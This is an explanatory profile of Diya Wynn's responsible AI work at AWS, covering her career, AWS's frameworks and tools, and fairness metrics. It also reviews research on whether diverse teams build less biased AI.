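# Diya Wynn on responsible AI and inclusion at Amazon Web Services

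## Who is Diya Wynn, and how did she build a responsible AI practice at AWS?

Diya Wynn is a technologist who works on responsible AI at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In 2020 she proposed a team to advise companies on the risks of the AI systems they build with AWS's services, and she went on to lead it. By December 2025 she had moved to public policy, where she deals with AI laws and regulations. Before AWS she spent about two decades at technology startups and in consulting. Nearly all public information about how the team began comes from Wynn or AWS.

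### AWS and the companies that build on it

AWS rents processing, storage and databases in Amazon's data centres to companies that would once have bought their own servers. Its sales rose 39.3% to $46 billion in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026 (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 (Bishop, *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*, 2026).

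Demand for AI drives much of that growth. AWS offers finished AI services as well as Amazon Bedrock, which lets customers use models from several developers in their own products. Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, according to company figures in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language report on Amazon's October earnings call. Jassy told investors that most companies would end up using several models at once, sometimes within a single application.

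Another company usually stands between AWS and the people an AI system affects. A bank might build a loan assistant on a model it rents from AWS. Applicants deal with the bank and may never learn that AWS was involved, while AWS does not choose the bank's data or decide how much weight a loan officer gives the assistant's answer. A fault in an AWS service can show up in many customers' products. A customer can also do harm with a service that works as intended, and Wynn's work at AWS began with this problem.

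Wynn gives two different figures for the number of customers who use AWS's AI and machine learning services. In *Responsible AI for the greater good* (2024), a profile by AWS's own careers team, she says "hundreds of thousands" in one place and more than 100,000 in another. The lower figure is safer to use.

### What "responsible AI" means

AWS's technical documentation defines responsible AI as designing, developing and using the technology "with the goal of maximizing benefits and minimizing risks". Wynn gives nearly the same definition in *Responsible AI is everybody’s job*, a late 2025 interview with MENA Tech, but adds deployment, when a system goes into real use. Neither definition specifies who should benefit, or how much risk to one group is acceptable for the benefit of another.

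AWS makes the idea more specific by dividing it into eight "dimensions", which AWS's *Responsible AI* describes as technical properties of every AI system:

- Fairness: how the system affects different groups of people.
- Explainability: whether people can understand and evaluate its outputs.
- Privacy and security: whether the developer obtains, uses and protects data and models properly.
- Safety: preventing harmful outputs and misuse.
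- Controllability: having ways to monitor and steer the system's behaviour.
- Veracity and robustness: whether outputs are correct, even when an input is unexpected or someone has designed it to cause errors.
- Governance: building good practice into the whole AI supply chain, from the companies that provide a system to those that deploy it.
- Transparency: telling people enough to choose whether and how to deal with the system.

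The list has grown from the six dimensions on an earlier AWS page, which did not include safety, controllability or veracity. That page described fairness in terms of how a system affects "different subpopulations of users", with gender and ethnicity as examples. The current wording is "different groups of stakeholders", which includes people who never use the system, such as the loan applicant above, but no longer names any group. Wynn talks most about the groups that the old wording named.

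Wynn told MENA Tech that her approach to responsible AI considers an organisation's culture, people and processes as well as its technology, and that even the staff who buy AI systems from vendors share the responsibility. This broad view comes partly from the work she did before she worked on AI ethics.

### Before the practice

Wynn grew up in the Bronx and studied computer science at Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta, and then the management of technology at New York University. She later took courses in AI and ethics at MIT Sloan School of Management and at Harvard, which GenWNow's *Diya Wynn* describes as executive programmes (short courses for working professionals). Early in her career, she worked in consulting and in start-ups, where she worked on scaling products until a larger company would buy them. Ragan's *Diya Wynn*, a conference biography, names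 none of these employers and gives no dates. An older biography, GenWNow's *Diya K. Wynn*, written sometime after 2020, credits her with 25 years in technology, which would put the start of her career in the mid-1990s.

Wynn joined AWS in 2017, according to a profile in Essence, a magazine for Black women, labelled "Sponsored by Amazon Web Services". She first helped organisations move their systems to the cloud and prepare their staff for the change, as she told The AI Economy (2024), an independent newsletter. Such a move can fail for reasons unrelated to software, for instance because no one has retrained the people who will run the new system. The work had little to do with AI, but her later advice on AI, which stresses leadership and training, looks a good deal like advice on a cloud move.

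In the same years, she also worked on inclusion within the company. The older GenWNow biography describes her as a leader of Women in Professional Services and an adviser to a Black employees' network in the same division. Professional Services, where she would later take her idea, is AWS's consulting arm, and its staff work directly on customers' projects.

### The proposal

Wynn dates the idea to about 2019, when she was still working on cloud projects. She told AWS's careers team that she had been thinking about how to prepare her two school-aged sons for future work, and that conversations about the future kept returning to big data, AI, robotics, and virtual and augmented reality. She noticed little diversity among the people shaping those fields, an absence that she said "can result in systems of inequity."

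A worry like that isn't enough to get a team funded at Amazon, and Wynn's account of how she made the case starts with customers. The fullest version is in *AWS and the Journey to Responsible AI with Diya Wynn*, an episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, whose host, Corey Quinn, advises companies on cutting their AWS bills. Quinn doubted that customers had been asking for such a service, and gave the example of a client who discovers that its image-recognition app is biased against Canadians. Wynn conceded that nobody put it that way, but said customers did ask what others were doing, whether there were tools to reduce bias, and how to think about privacy, which often came up first, along with security.

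To find this out, AWS surveyed some employees who dealt with customers. The method was sensible but indirect, since it recorded what staff remembered customers asking. Wynn didn't say how many people replied or how often each question came up. She also told Quinn that part of the job was to see needs before customers voiced them. The practice therefore seems to have been based partly on existing demand and partly on an expectation that more would follow.

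She put the case in writing, in what Amazon calls a narrative. Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, explained the custom in *To our shareowners*, Amazon's annual letter for 2017. Staff write a six-page memo in prose instead of presenting slides, and everyone at the meeting reads it in silence before the discussion starts. Bezos thought a good memo could take a week or more, because its writers have to redraft it, ask colleagues to improve it, set it aside for a couple of days and then edit it again. By tradition, the memo comes from the whole team and doesn't name its authors.

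The custom lets junior and mid-level employees put ideas in front of people who control budgets. Wynn stressed to Quinn that anyone can write a narrative, whatever their rank. The writer also has to make a convincing case on paper, with evidence, which Wynn presumably drew from the survey.

According to Essence, Wynn presented her case to the leaders of Professional Services in 2020, as an answer to customers' growing need for support in "tech ethics", and they approved and funded it. The AI Economy reported in May 2024 that she had set up AWS's first responsible AI practice four years earlier. Both accounts rest on interviews with Wynn, so their agreement is weak confirmation. But the older GenWNow biography, which dates from near the time, already gives her title as Principal Machine Learning Ethicist and describes her as setting strategy and working with customers on the risks of AI, so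 she had clearly moved into the field by then.

In consulting, a "practice" is a specialised department, and Wynn compared hers to one that serves financial companies. One of its first tasks was to develop a framework, a repeatable series of steps for taking a customer through the risks of a system, which became known as AWS Ratio. She also started a programme to train colleagues from different disciplines as Responsible AI Champions, who would bring the subject to their own teams. She told Quinn that a question about an AI system might involve law, social science or ethics as well as engineering, and that the answer could differ between countries. Her examples of possible harm included police wrongly arresting someone whom a system had misidentified.

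When customers asked what other companies were doing about responsible AI, the answer was that few had got far. Wynn said that at AWS, too, "we don't have all the answers; we're on a journey like them."

### From customers to public policy

Wynn was a Senior Practice Manager by May 2022, when the analyst firm RedMonk (2022) published a conversation with her, and she kept that title through 2023. Tech Brew's *How AWS helps companies manage AI responsibly* (2023) described her that September as leading the practice. In June 2024, the podcast host Kevin Werbach still introduced her as the leader of a team that helps customers (Werbach (2024), in *Diya Wynn*).

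Eighteen months later, Wynn had a different job. "My role is in public policy," she told MENA Tech at re:Invent 2025, AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas. Tech Talks Daily's *How AWS Is Building Trust Into Responsible AI Adoption* (2025), a podcast episode released on December 21, gives her title as Principal for Responsible AI and Global AI Public Policy. She must have changed roles between the summer of 2024 and the end of 2025, and 2025 is more likely because Ragan Training's *Diya Wynn* lists her under the policy title and as a speaker since that year. ASU+GSV Summit's *Diya Wynn*, an undated biography, gives what looks like an intermediate title, "Principal, Responsible AI Lead".

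Her biographies are a poor guide to anything more exact. Many of them say that she "started and led" AWS's work with customers on responsible AI, but the past tense isn't evidence that she had left. Ropes & Gray's *International IP Summit Biographies* uses the same phrase in 2023, when she was still running the practice. World Economic Forum's *Diya Wynn* still gives her old title, Senior Practice Manager. The latest firm date for her policy title is December 2025, and she may have changed jobs again since.

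The move was less abrupt than it looks from her titles, since she was already meeting legislators and policymakers around the world while she ran the practice, according to her Ropes & Gray biography. She told MENA Tech that some teams at AWS evaluate and test systems alongside the groups that build them, governance staff check whether the company complies with new rules, and her own team now works on how responsible AI relates to law and regulation. When she makes statements from late 2025 on, her job therefore includes representing AWS's views to governments. In the earlier interviews she spoke as the head of a consulting team, which had different reasons to present AWS well.

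### Public profile

Wynn speaks often in public. In 2022 she presented at re:Invent, a conference that drew more than 50,000 people. Her World Economic Forum profile lists a speaking appearance at MIT EmTech Digital, a technology conference, and guest lectures at Stanford's design institute, Morehouse College and Bowie State University. Most of her awards date from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, when the press was looking for people who could explain AI. NCWIT's *Diya K. Wynn* lists the responsible AI prize in VentureBeat's Women in AI awards and places in Business Insider's top 15 people in enterprise AI, its top 100 in AI, and the 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics list. These honours are evidence of her standing in the industry, but they don't measure whether the customers she advised built better systems.

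Not all the sources on Wynn are independent of AWS. The company wrote one of the two most detailed profiles and paid for the other, in Essence. The conference biographies share whole sentences, evidently from a single original, so five that agree count as one source. The AI Economy, Tech Brew and Quinn are independent of the company, and Quinn had once published an essay calling machine learning a "marvelously executed scam". He pressed her harder than most on the reasons for the practice and the risks of the technology, but he did not ask her to name a customer whose system had changed because of her team's advice.

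## How does she tell companies to put responsible AI into practice?

Wynn's advice to companies is mostly about how they organise themselves. She asks them to work on culture, people, processes and technology together. She told MENA Tech that staff have to feel responsible for what a system does, and that they need clear roles and the right skills. She also said companies should check a system at every stage of its life, using tools that make the checks easier.

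Wynn seems to have added culture to her advice later. In an October 2021 talk, which DataEthics4All's *Accelerating AI Adoption* reproduces, she spoke of "people, process and technology", a formula consultants had long applied to almost any business change. By May 2024 she was telling The AI Economy that companies also needed a "culture of responsibility". A company can train its engineers and buy good tools but still promote whoever launches first. Sweeney (2025), in *Fundamentals of a Responsible AI Framework*, quotes Wynn as wanting responsible AI to fit a company's structure and incentives, so that the pressure doesn't come only from regulators, but she gives no example of an incentive that companies should change.

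### Where to start

She recommends the same three steps to companies of every size. A company first chooses its dimensions of responsible AI and decides how to test and measure each one. Measurement is the harder part. For example, to test whether its loan assistant is truthful, a bank has to collect the questions customers ask, agree on the right answers and decide how many wrong answers it will tolerate.

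Next, the company needs leaders who will fund the work and hold teams to it, not just sponsor a few experiments. The last step is to educate every team that works with AI, beginning with a shared definition of responsible AI. Wynn told Sweeney that the training should cover how the company uses AI and governs data, as well as practical skills such as detecting bias and assessing a system's impact.

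The job-search site Indeed offers an example of the first step, though Wynn has not described it. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, published by Kazuya, contains an automatically generated transcript of a talk by Lewis Baker, Indeed's head of responsible AI, and Mike Diamond, who leads responsible AI products at AWS. Baker brought colleagues from many departments together in a room for about three hours to agree on what a good product looked like. They wrote this down as an "AI constitution", which developers consult when they design something new. Baker's own team focuses on safety, fairness, transparency and veracity, because Indeed already has strong security, privacy and governance teams.

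After the three steps, what a company does next depends on how much AI it uses and how experienced it is. Wynn warned MENA Tech that copying a global company's whole system would overwhelm a small start-up. But she also told Sweeney that companies should assess the impact of all their AI systems and match the safeguards to the risk. For a small firm, that presumably means a page of notes on a low-risk tool and a proper study of anything that affects people's jobs or money.

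### Who does the work

Wynn recommends dividing the work by role. Procurement staff need to know what to ask a vendor before they buy an AI system. She told The AI Economy that product managers should decide what "fair" means for the product and write it into the design. Data curators have to make sure the data reflects all the communities the product will serve, and testers then check the finished system against the original requirements.

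The order matters because testers can't check for something that nobody wrote down, which is also why she keeps telling companies to start early. Diamond's practical reason for starting early is that in some companies, responsible AI comes up only when a product reaches the auditors, and by then the builders may have to redesign it. He said specialists at one healthcare company had more than 1,000 AI projects waiting for review.

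A backlog like that is a good reason to spread the work around, but a job that everyone shares may be neglected. To avoid this, Wynn suggested to Sweeney that companies name a responsible AI leader in each business unit. She is more flexible about who should oversee the whole effort. She told MENA Tech that a security or risk department that already runs audits is a natural choice, but that the legal department or a new specialist centre could also do it.

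### AWS Ratio and training

Her 2021 talk gives the fullest description of AWS Ratio, her team's framework for customers. At each stage of Ratio, the team raises questions, looks for gaps and risks, and then helps the customer put better practices in place.

In the same talk, Wynn said her team had defined "seven pillars" to help companies design, develop, deploy and operate AI responsibly. They cover who is responsible for what and when, and how to monitor a system over time. She finished by describing how the team takes customers through the pillars, from the first discussions to a working product. The "seven-pillar framework" she described to the technology site The New Stack in 2023 is therefore very probably Ratio, or the core of it. She did not list the pillars in the talk, but they sound more like areas of work than like AWS's dimensions, which are properties of a system.

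Wynn presented Ratio as a way to address a shortage of skills. She cited a Deloitte study that, by her account, found that organisations knew about the risk of bias but lacked the skills to deal with it. Her training programmes are based on the same thinking.

AWS staff who join the Responsible AI Champions programme learn as a group about the main issues and the company's strategy, then raise them with customers as well as colleagues. AWS calls the champions a global team of experts but gives no figures for how many people have taken part or what they changed afterwards.

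Her best example of customer training is an insurance company that came to AWS knowing its data contained bias. She told Tech Brew that the company wanted its staff to understand the bias and learn to build AI that reduced it. Her team built a training programme from AWS's internal material and outside sources.

Training was a reasonable response to the request, but it did not change the data. Someone at the insurer still had to find better records, correct the old ones or avoid using them for certain decisions. Wynn did not say whether anyone did, or whether customers were later treated more fairly.

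### AI Service Cards

AWS publishes AI Service Cards to tell customers what an AI service is for and where it may fail. It released the first ones at re:Invent in 2022. They build on model cards, which describe a single machine learning model. Wynn said on Screaming in the Cloud that a model card may not be enough when one service uses several models. A customer needs to know how the whole service behaves, including any filters around the models.

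AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), the card for a model that reads text, images and video and replies in text, shows how detailed these cards have become. It works through one use, writing product descriptions for an online catalogue. AWS gives the model a list of facts about a box of bin bags and checks that the answer doesn't contradict the facts, leave out key information, contain unsafe language or ramble. It tells customers to set their own standard and have several people judge each answer.

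The limits are probably the most useful part of the card. AWS warns customers not to rely on the model for professional advice in fields such as medicine, law or finance. The model supports more than 200 languages, but AWS has optimised it for only 15 and intends its built-in guardrails only for those. A company serving speakers of another language, such as Swahili, would learn that it has to do much more testing itself.

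AWS openly withholds some information about Nova 2 Lite. The model can work through a hard problem step by step before it answers. Customers pay for those steps but see only the word "redacted" in their place, and AWS advises anyone who needs to audit the model's reasoning to consider this carefully. The card lists only broad types of training data sources, such as licensed and publicly available data. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reviews the public summaries that developers write about their training data. AIAL's *Amazon Nova 2* reports that its reviewers could not find one for this model.

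Such gaps are common. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 AI companies an average score of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, so a large supplier can disclose far more than most do.

The distinction Wynn drew in 2022 has also become less clear. AWS now has a separate page for Nova 2 Lite that it calls a model card, and that page links to a "model/service card" for details.

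### The essay assistant

The most concrete advice under Wynn's own name is in a June 2024 blog post, *Getting Started with Responsible Generative AI* (Wynn, 2024). She imagines a team building an AI assistant that helps students improve their essays. For each of the eight dimensions, she asks a question and proposes a control.

| Dimension | Her question | Her control |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the assistant represent different writing styles, topics and cultures? | Run a varied set of prompts and look for differences in the tone, quality and type of suggestions |
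| Explainability | How can students understand why they got a suggestion? | Use attention visualisation to highlight the text that most influenced it |
| Robustness and veracity | Can someone trick the model into false or plagiarised writing? | Filter risky prompts, then check answers for errors and plagiarism and block the bad ones |
| Privacy and security | Can the assistant work without students' personal information? | Tell students to leave it out, stop the system from accepting it, and encrypt all data |
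| Governance | How can the code enforce the team's guidelines? | Add automatic tests, for instance to verify that content filters or bias checks are present |
| Safety | How can the team protect students from harmful content? | Block banned words, toxic language and sensitive topics, and send repeat violations to a person |
| Controllability | How can users control what the assistant does? | Let students choose how much help they get, and let administrators send content for human review |
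| Transparency | How can the team explain the system's abilities, limits and biases? | Publish clear disclosures, using model and service cards as a source |

Most of this advice is sensible, and a small team could start on it within a week, but a few of the controls are weaker than they look.

Attention visualisation is the most doubtful technique. When a language model processes a word, it gives more weight to some of the surrounding words than to others, and a visualisation highlights the ones with the most weight. But a large model repeats this calculation many times across its layers and combines the results with other calculations, so a word can get a lot of weight at one point and have little effect on the final suggestion. The team could test this by changing the highlighted sentence and running the model again. If the suggestion stays the same, the highlight has misled the student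 about what was wrong with the essay. Wynn's post does not include such a test.

Many teams couldn't produce the highlights anyway, because a company that rents a model usually gets only the text of its answers, not the calculations behind them.

Not everyone at AWS supports explainability, either. The company's community site carries an attendee's account of a re:Invent session on responsible AI (AWS, 2024). The attendee asked the two speakers about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and was surprised to hear that they would not consider explainability a best practice. This is one person's recollection, but the speakers' reported view differs sharply from Wynn's list, where explainability comes second.

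The safety control could easily block legitimate work. A student writing about genocide, or about the suicides in *Romeo and Juliet*, needs words that a crude filter would ban. AWS has since moved towards filters that consider context, according to an AWS article by Helena Yin Koeppl, who advises executives at AWS customers. Personal information raises a similar problem, because some of students' most important essays, such as those for university applications, are about their own lives.

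Wynn also treats the eight dimensions separately, but they can conflict in practice. For example, the team may need to know which group each student belongs to in order to check whether the assistant helps some groups less than others, but under the privacy control, it should not collect that information.

The test for the governance control checks only that a content filter is present, so it will pass even if the filter catches almost nothing. The team would also need to send the filter harmful text and measure how much it stops.

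### Guardrails and the Responsible AI Lens

AWS sells several of these controls ready-made. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails filters harmful text and images, removes sensitive information and checks for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It also works with models that a customer runs elsewhere, so the essay team could configure it instead of writing its own filters.

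AWS advertises that Guardrails blocks "up to 88%" of harmful content, so even by its own best-case figure, 12 of every 100 harmful items get through. AWS also claims 99% accuracy for a separate feature that uses formal logic to check answers against rules. Koeppl gives the example of a system that compares invoices with purchase orders and spending limits. This kind of check suits rules that someone can write down exactly, so it would not suit an instruction like "be fair to every student."

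Baker's talk shows how much work a company may have to do around its filters. Before Indeed released Career Scout, a chatbot that gives career advice, his team had a second AI model attack it in several thousand conversations, trying to provoke discrimination, run scams or extract someone's Social Security number. Since the launch, filters have checked the chatbot's replies and replaced those that break the rules. The team also studies a large sample of unflagged conversations to find what the filters missed. Wynn's post includes nothing like this last step, which is the one most likely to expose a weak filter.

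The Responsible AI Lens is closer to the advice Wynn's team used to give in person. In 2022 she compared her work to AWS's Well-Architected Framework, a free set of questions and best practices for building on its cloud. Three years later, AWS added the lens to that framework. Diamond said the lens came from the practices AWS's own product teams follow, and he did not mention Ratio.

AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025) has eight groups of questions covering a project from design to operation. A team starts by defining the use narrowly, since a vague purpose brings in more risks. It then considers what could go wrong for each group of people affected and ranks those risks by severity and likelihood. Before building anything, it sets release criteria, the test results that the system must reach before launch. The team measures the same things once the system is in use. At the end, AWS's tool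 produces a list of risks and a plan for improvement.

AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* also covers conflicts between goals, which Wynn's post left out. It tells teams to map where one goal limits another, such as strict privacy making a model harder to explain, then decide how much of each limitation they will accept and write down why.

All of this guidance is optional. AWS asks teams to consider it and lets them decide which questions apply. That flexibility is useful to a careful team, but it also makes it possible to skip a question the team would fail.

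### Whether any of it reduces harm

A company could follow all of this advice and still treat people badly. Wynn told Sweeney that responsible AI should not become "a tick-the-box exercise", and AWS also warns customers not to use the Lens as a checklist for compliance or assurance. But most of the results that AWS and its customers have publicised measure effort or business success rather than how people are treated.

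Baker reported that Indeed had 17 active guardrails and processed 10.6 million AI responses a month. Those figures measure the system's size, but not how many job seekers got harmful advice before and after the guardrails were added. Koeppl cites research by Accenture and AWS that suggests companies with strong responsible AI can expect 18% more revenue from AI and 21% fewer lost customers. AWS sells tools for responsible AI, and neither number measures harm.

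Diamond presented a figure on harm from the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks reports of AI incidents and hazards. It counted 509 in October 2025, 95% more than a year earlier. The general trend is therefore not evidence that the tools work, but it doesn't prove that they fail either, because far more people were using AI by then and the count covers companies that never adopted the tools.

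Wynn also gave no measured results for her own two examples, only descriptions of the help AWS provided. Besides the insurer, she told Tech Brew about a cosmetics company that wanted to use images of its customers to recommend products during the pandemic. Her team advised the company on handling feedback and serving all of its customers.

A better test would not be hard to design. The insurer could have run its old and new models on the same past cases and compared the errors for each group of customers, ideally with an outsider checking the work. Companies that use the Lens properly should already have much of what they need, since AWS tells them to set their thresholds before launch and keep a record for auditors. But the companies own those records and have little reason to publish a bad result.

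## Why does she think inclusion makes AI less harmful, and does the evidence agree?

Wynn's argument for inclusion starts with the people who build AI. "We all have bias," she said on Screaming in the Cloud, describing it as the mental shortcuts people take when they have too much information. Background, schooling and experience shape those shortcuts. She wants people to notice and interrupt them before they lead to a harmful decision.

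Historical data carry biases of their own, which can arise without anyone intending them. One example is Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of more than 15,000 images of faces. Only 7% of the images show Black people, according to research cited in *Discriminating Systems*, a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019). The images came from news media of the early 2000s, which mostly featured white men in positions of celebrity and power.

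A team whose members have had similar lives may not notice such a gap. Wynn told Quinn that some biases persist because "we don't have enough of the right perspectives in the room", and that teams should involve "the outliers". Otherwise, she told MENA Tech, a product can look successful in one narrow context while the disadvantage it creates for other people goes unnoticed.

In Essence, she compared this with seat belts. According to the article, designers in the 1950s fitted the modern belt to men's bodies because most drivers were men, and women then suffered serious injuries at a higher rate. It dates the first crash tests with typical female proportions to 2022. The analogy explains well how a product can suit its designers' idea of a normal user and hurt someone else, but it doesn't explain the remedy as well. A woman on the design team might have asked about smaller drivers, but someone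 would still have had to test the belt on smaller bodies.

The cosmetics company that Wynn's team advised ran a similar risk when it planned to replace shop assistants' advice with computer vision, software that interprets images. An assistant who picks the wrong shade can see the mistake and try another, but software trained mostly on pictures of light skin may repeat the mistake with one dark-skinned customer after another, and many will leave without complaining. This is presumably why the team's advice covered feedback.

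Wynn's idea of bias extends beyond race and gender. One of her examples is a model trained on commercial data that fails in a religious or public-sector setting. It might treat a church's congregation as customers. A team could be mixed by race and gender and still miss this if none of its members had worked outside business.

Most managers can't rehire a whole team for one product, so Wynn suggests they use personas (profiles of imagined users), checklists, outside advisers and the company's own diversity officers. The outside advisers are probably the most useful of these because, unlike personas, they can contradict the team. The people who write a persona may also give it their own assumptions.

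### Testing each group separately

Wynn told Tech Brew that a fair system performs equally well for different subgroups, such as people of different ethnicities, sexual orientations or abilities, though the details depend on the use. That means measuring performance for each group separately, since an overall average can hide poor performance for one group.

Suppose a cosmetics company tests its recommendations on 1,000 users. Of the 900 with light or medium skin, 837 (93%) get a correct match, compared with 63 of the 100 with dark skin. That makes 900 correct matches in total, so the company can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, although users with dark skin are more than five times as likely to get a wrong match.

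The average is also a poor guide to what the company should fix. If accuracy for the larger group rises by two points, to 95%, the company gains 18 correct matches and its average rises to 91.8%. Raising the smaller group's accuracy by 18 points, to 81%, would produce the same average. A manager who watches only the average has no reason to choose the second improvement, which is probably harder.

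Small groups are difficult to measure, too. A random sample of 100 users would include only about ten with dark skin, so a single wrong match would change their score by ten percentage points. The company therefore has to make them a larger share of the test than they are of its customers. It should also test combinations of characteristics, which West and colleagues criticize many studies of bias for neglecting. Results can look acceptable for women overall and for dark-skinned users overall but be much worse for dark-skinned women.

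AWS's tool for this work is SageMaker Clarify, which Wynn said the company both uses itself and offers to customers. It tests for bias in the training data and again once the model is in use. The later test matters because the users may change, for example when the cosmetics company launches its app in another country. But a tool can only compare groups that someone has thought to define and label.

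### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Wynn gave Tech Brew two versions of her standard. She first asked for equal performance across groups. Later, while discussing AI Service Cards, she said AWS wanted "no statistical difference in the output". She was probably speaking loosely, but the two standards can conflict when the outcome a system predicts is more common in one group than in another.

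A hypothetical bank has 1,000 loan applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 800 would repay a loan, and in group B, 500 would. A perfect model approves exactly the people who would repay, so it performs equally well for both groups. Its output still differs, because it approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. To approve 65% of each, the bank would have to refuse 150 people in group A who would repay and lend to 150 in group B who would not.

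Real models make mistakes, which adds another conflict. Suppose that in both groups, the bank's model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would not repay | 200 | 500 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Approved but would not repay | 40 | 100 |
| Share of approved applicants who would repay | 94.7% | 81.8% |

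The model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but a smaller share of the people it approves in group B repay. Better engineering can shrink this gap but can't close it unless the model stops approving people who won't repay. If *b* is the share of a group's applicants who would repay (the base rate), *t* is the share of those applicants the model approves, and *f* is the share of the other applicants it approves, then the share of approved applicants who repay is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If two groups have the same *t* and *f* but different *b*, this share must differ between them whenever *f* is above zero.

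Researchers call equal approval rates "statistical parity" and comparable error rates "equalized odds". De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) point out in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* that making a system fairer by one definition can make it less fair by another, and may also make it less accurate.

Wynn's standard of equal performance doesn't specify which kind of equality a company should choose, and the choice depends on which mistakes seem worse. A bank worries about loans that won't be repaid, while an applicant worries about being unfairly refused. The base rates may also reflect past discrimination, for example if group B has had worse access to jobs. Mathematics can't settle the choice, which is a good reason to give the people affected a say, as Wynn recommends.

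### Does a diverse team build fairer AI?

Wynn's claim about teams is harder to support. She told Quinn that an AI Now study, which she recalled as being from 2019, had found that individuals sometimes introduce bias into systems. She probably meant *Discriminating Systems*, although the institute published another broad report, *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), that December.

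*Discriminating Systems* reviews existing research rather than reporting an experiment. When it came out, women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. West and colleagues argue that discrimination in the industry's workplaces and bias in its products are "two versions of the same problem". But they blame institutions and the distribution of power much more than individual prejudice, so the report supports Wynn's call for diversity better than it supports her summary of the report.

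In one example, Amazon built an experimental tool to rank job applicants by comparing them with people it had hired before. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Engineers changed it to treat such terms neutrally but still could not guarantee that it would be fair to women, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. A more diverse team might have seen the problem sooner, but it would have had the same hiring records to work with.

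*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate the effect of the data from that of the programmers. About 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from the kind of information on a job application. Most were taking a university machine learning course, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers ran the programs on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew. They also fed in pairs of candidates identical except for gender, to see whether the predictions changed.

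The researchers assigned the engineers at random to one of four conditions:

- Training data with realistic gaps in whom it covered.
- Training data without those gaps.
- The flawed data, with a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The flawed data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for such gaps.

Flawed data caused most of the bias, and engineers with better data produced less of it. About a third of the improvement came from effort, since engineers with better data spent longer on their programs and responded more to incentives. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code.

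The press did not always report this accurately. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, contradicts the article's explanation that individual engineers were more or less equally biased.

Diversity helped in a different way, by making errors less alike. Two men's programs were more likely to make the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions removed few of them. Averaging across genders cancelled out more. If two programs have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, so averaging halves the variance when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and doesn't reduce it when they are identical (ρ = 1). This makes predictions more accurate but not necessarily fairer, because if both programs underrate women by five points, their average does too.

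The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that hiring a woman or a minority engineer will by itself make code less biased. It is weaker evidence against Wynn, who expects people to learn from one another. Each engineer programmed alone, and the researchers combined the programs afterwards, so nobody could tell a colleague that the data had left someone out. The engineers also couldn't choose a different task or collect their own data. Only about 5% of them, around 20 people across four conditions, were Black or Latino.

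Interviews with developers fit Wynn's account better. In mid-2024, de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 25 people working on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. One project was a translator for Brazilian Sign Language. One participant said that having a deaf person involved "completely changed the way we worked." Another described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin, because standard models had not represented them. This example is the best argument for Wynn's position, since a tool such as Clarify won't find a problem for people with vitiligo unless someone thinks of them as a group.

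These are still only the participants' opinions. The researchers did not measure bias in the finished systems or compare them with the work of less diverse teams. Participants weren't anonymous and may have said what seemed socially acceptable. None of them reported conflict, although earlier studies found that demographic diversity can increase tension in software teams, sometimes without improving their performance.

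A later paper, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026), lists a homogeneous team among six warning signs of unfairness, along with unbalanced data and improvised testing. It appears to use the same projects and interviews, so it adds little independent support.

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Sundar and Jang (2025) tested more directly whether ordinary users notice biased data. They ran three online experiments with 769 people and a prototype that recognised emotions in faces. In one version, the happy faces in the training data were white and the unhappy ones Black. Most participants noticed no bias. Penn State's summary, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, adds that the last experiment included equal numbers of Black and white participants. The Black participants were more likely to spot the problem, but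 often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

Who looks at the data can matter, as Wynn says, but even people from the affected group miss a lot of the bias in it. Most participants became suspicious only when they saw the system make more mistakes with one race. A company would be unwise to rely on a diverse team's instincts when it could measure the system's results for each group.

### What training can do

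Wynn also wants developers, product managers and data scientists to learn how their own biases affect a design. Cowgill and colleagues' experiment suggests that awareness is not enough. The simple reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making errors less scattered rather than by reducing bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper did reduce bias. Most did not follow its advice, though, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

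A good course would therefore have engineers correct a flawed dataset themselves and check the result before they work on a real product. A course that only explains bias might make people feel more careful without much changing the systems they build.

### Schools, future work and access for founders

Wynn's interest in education began with her sons' future work and extends beyond companies. She told AWS's careers team that responsible AI needs "greater diverse representation" and that she hopes young people will consider working in it. According to her World Economic Forum profile, she has also given a guest lecture for a data science camp that trains high-school students.

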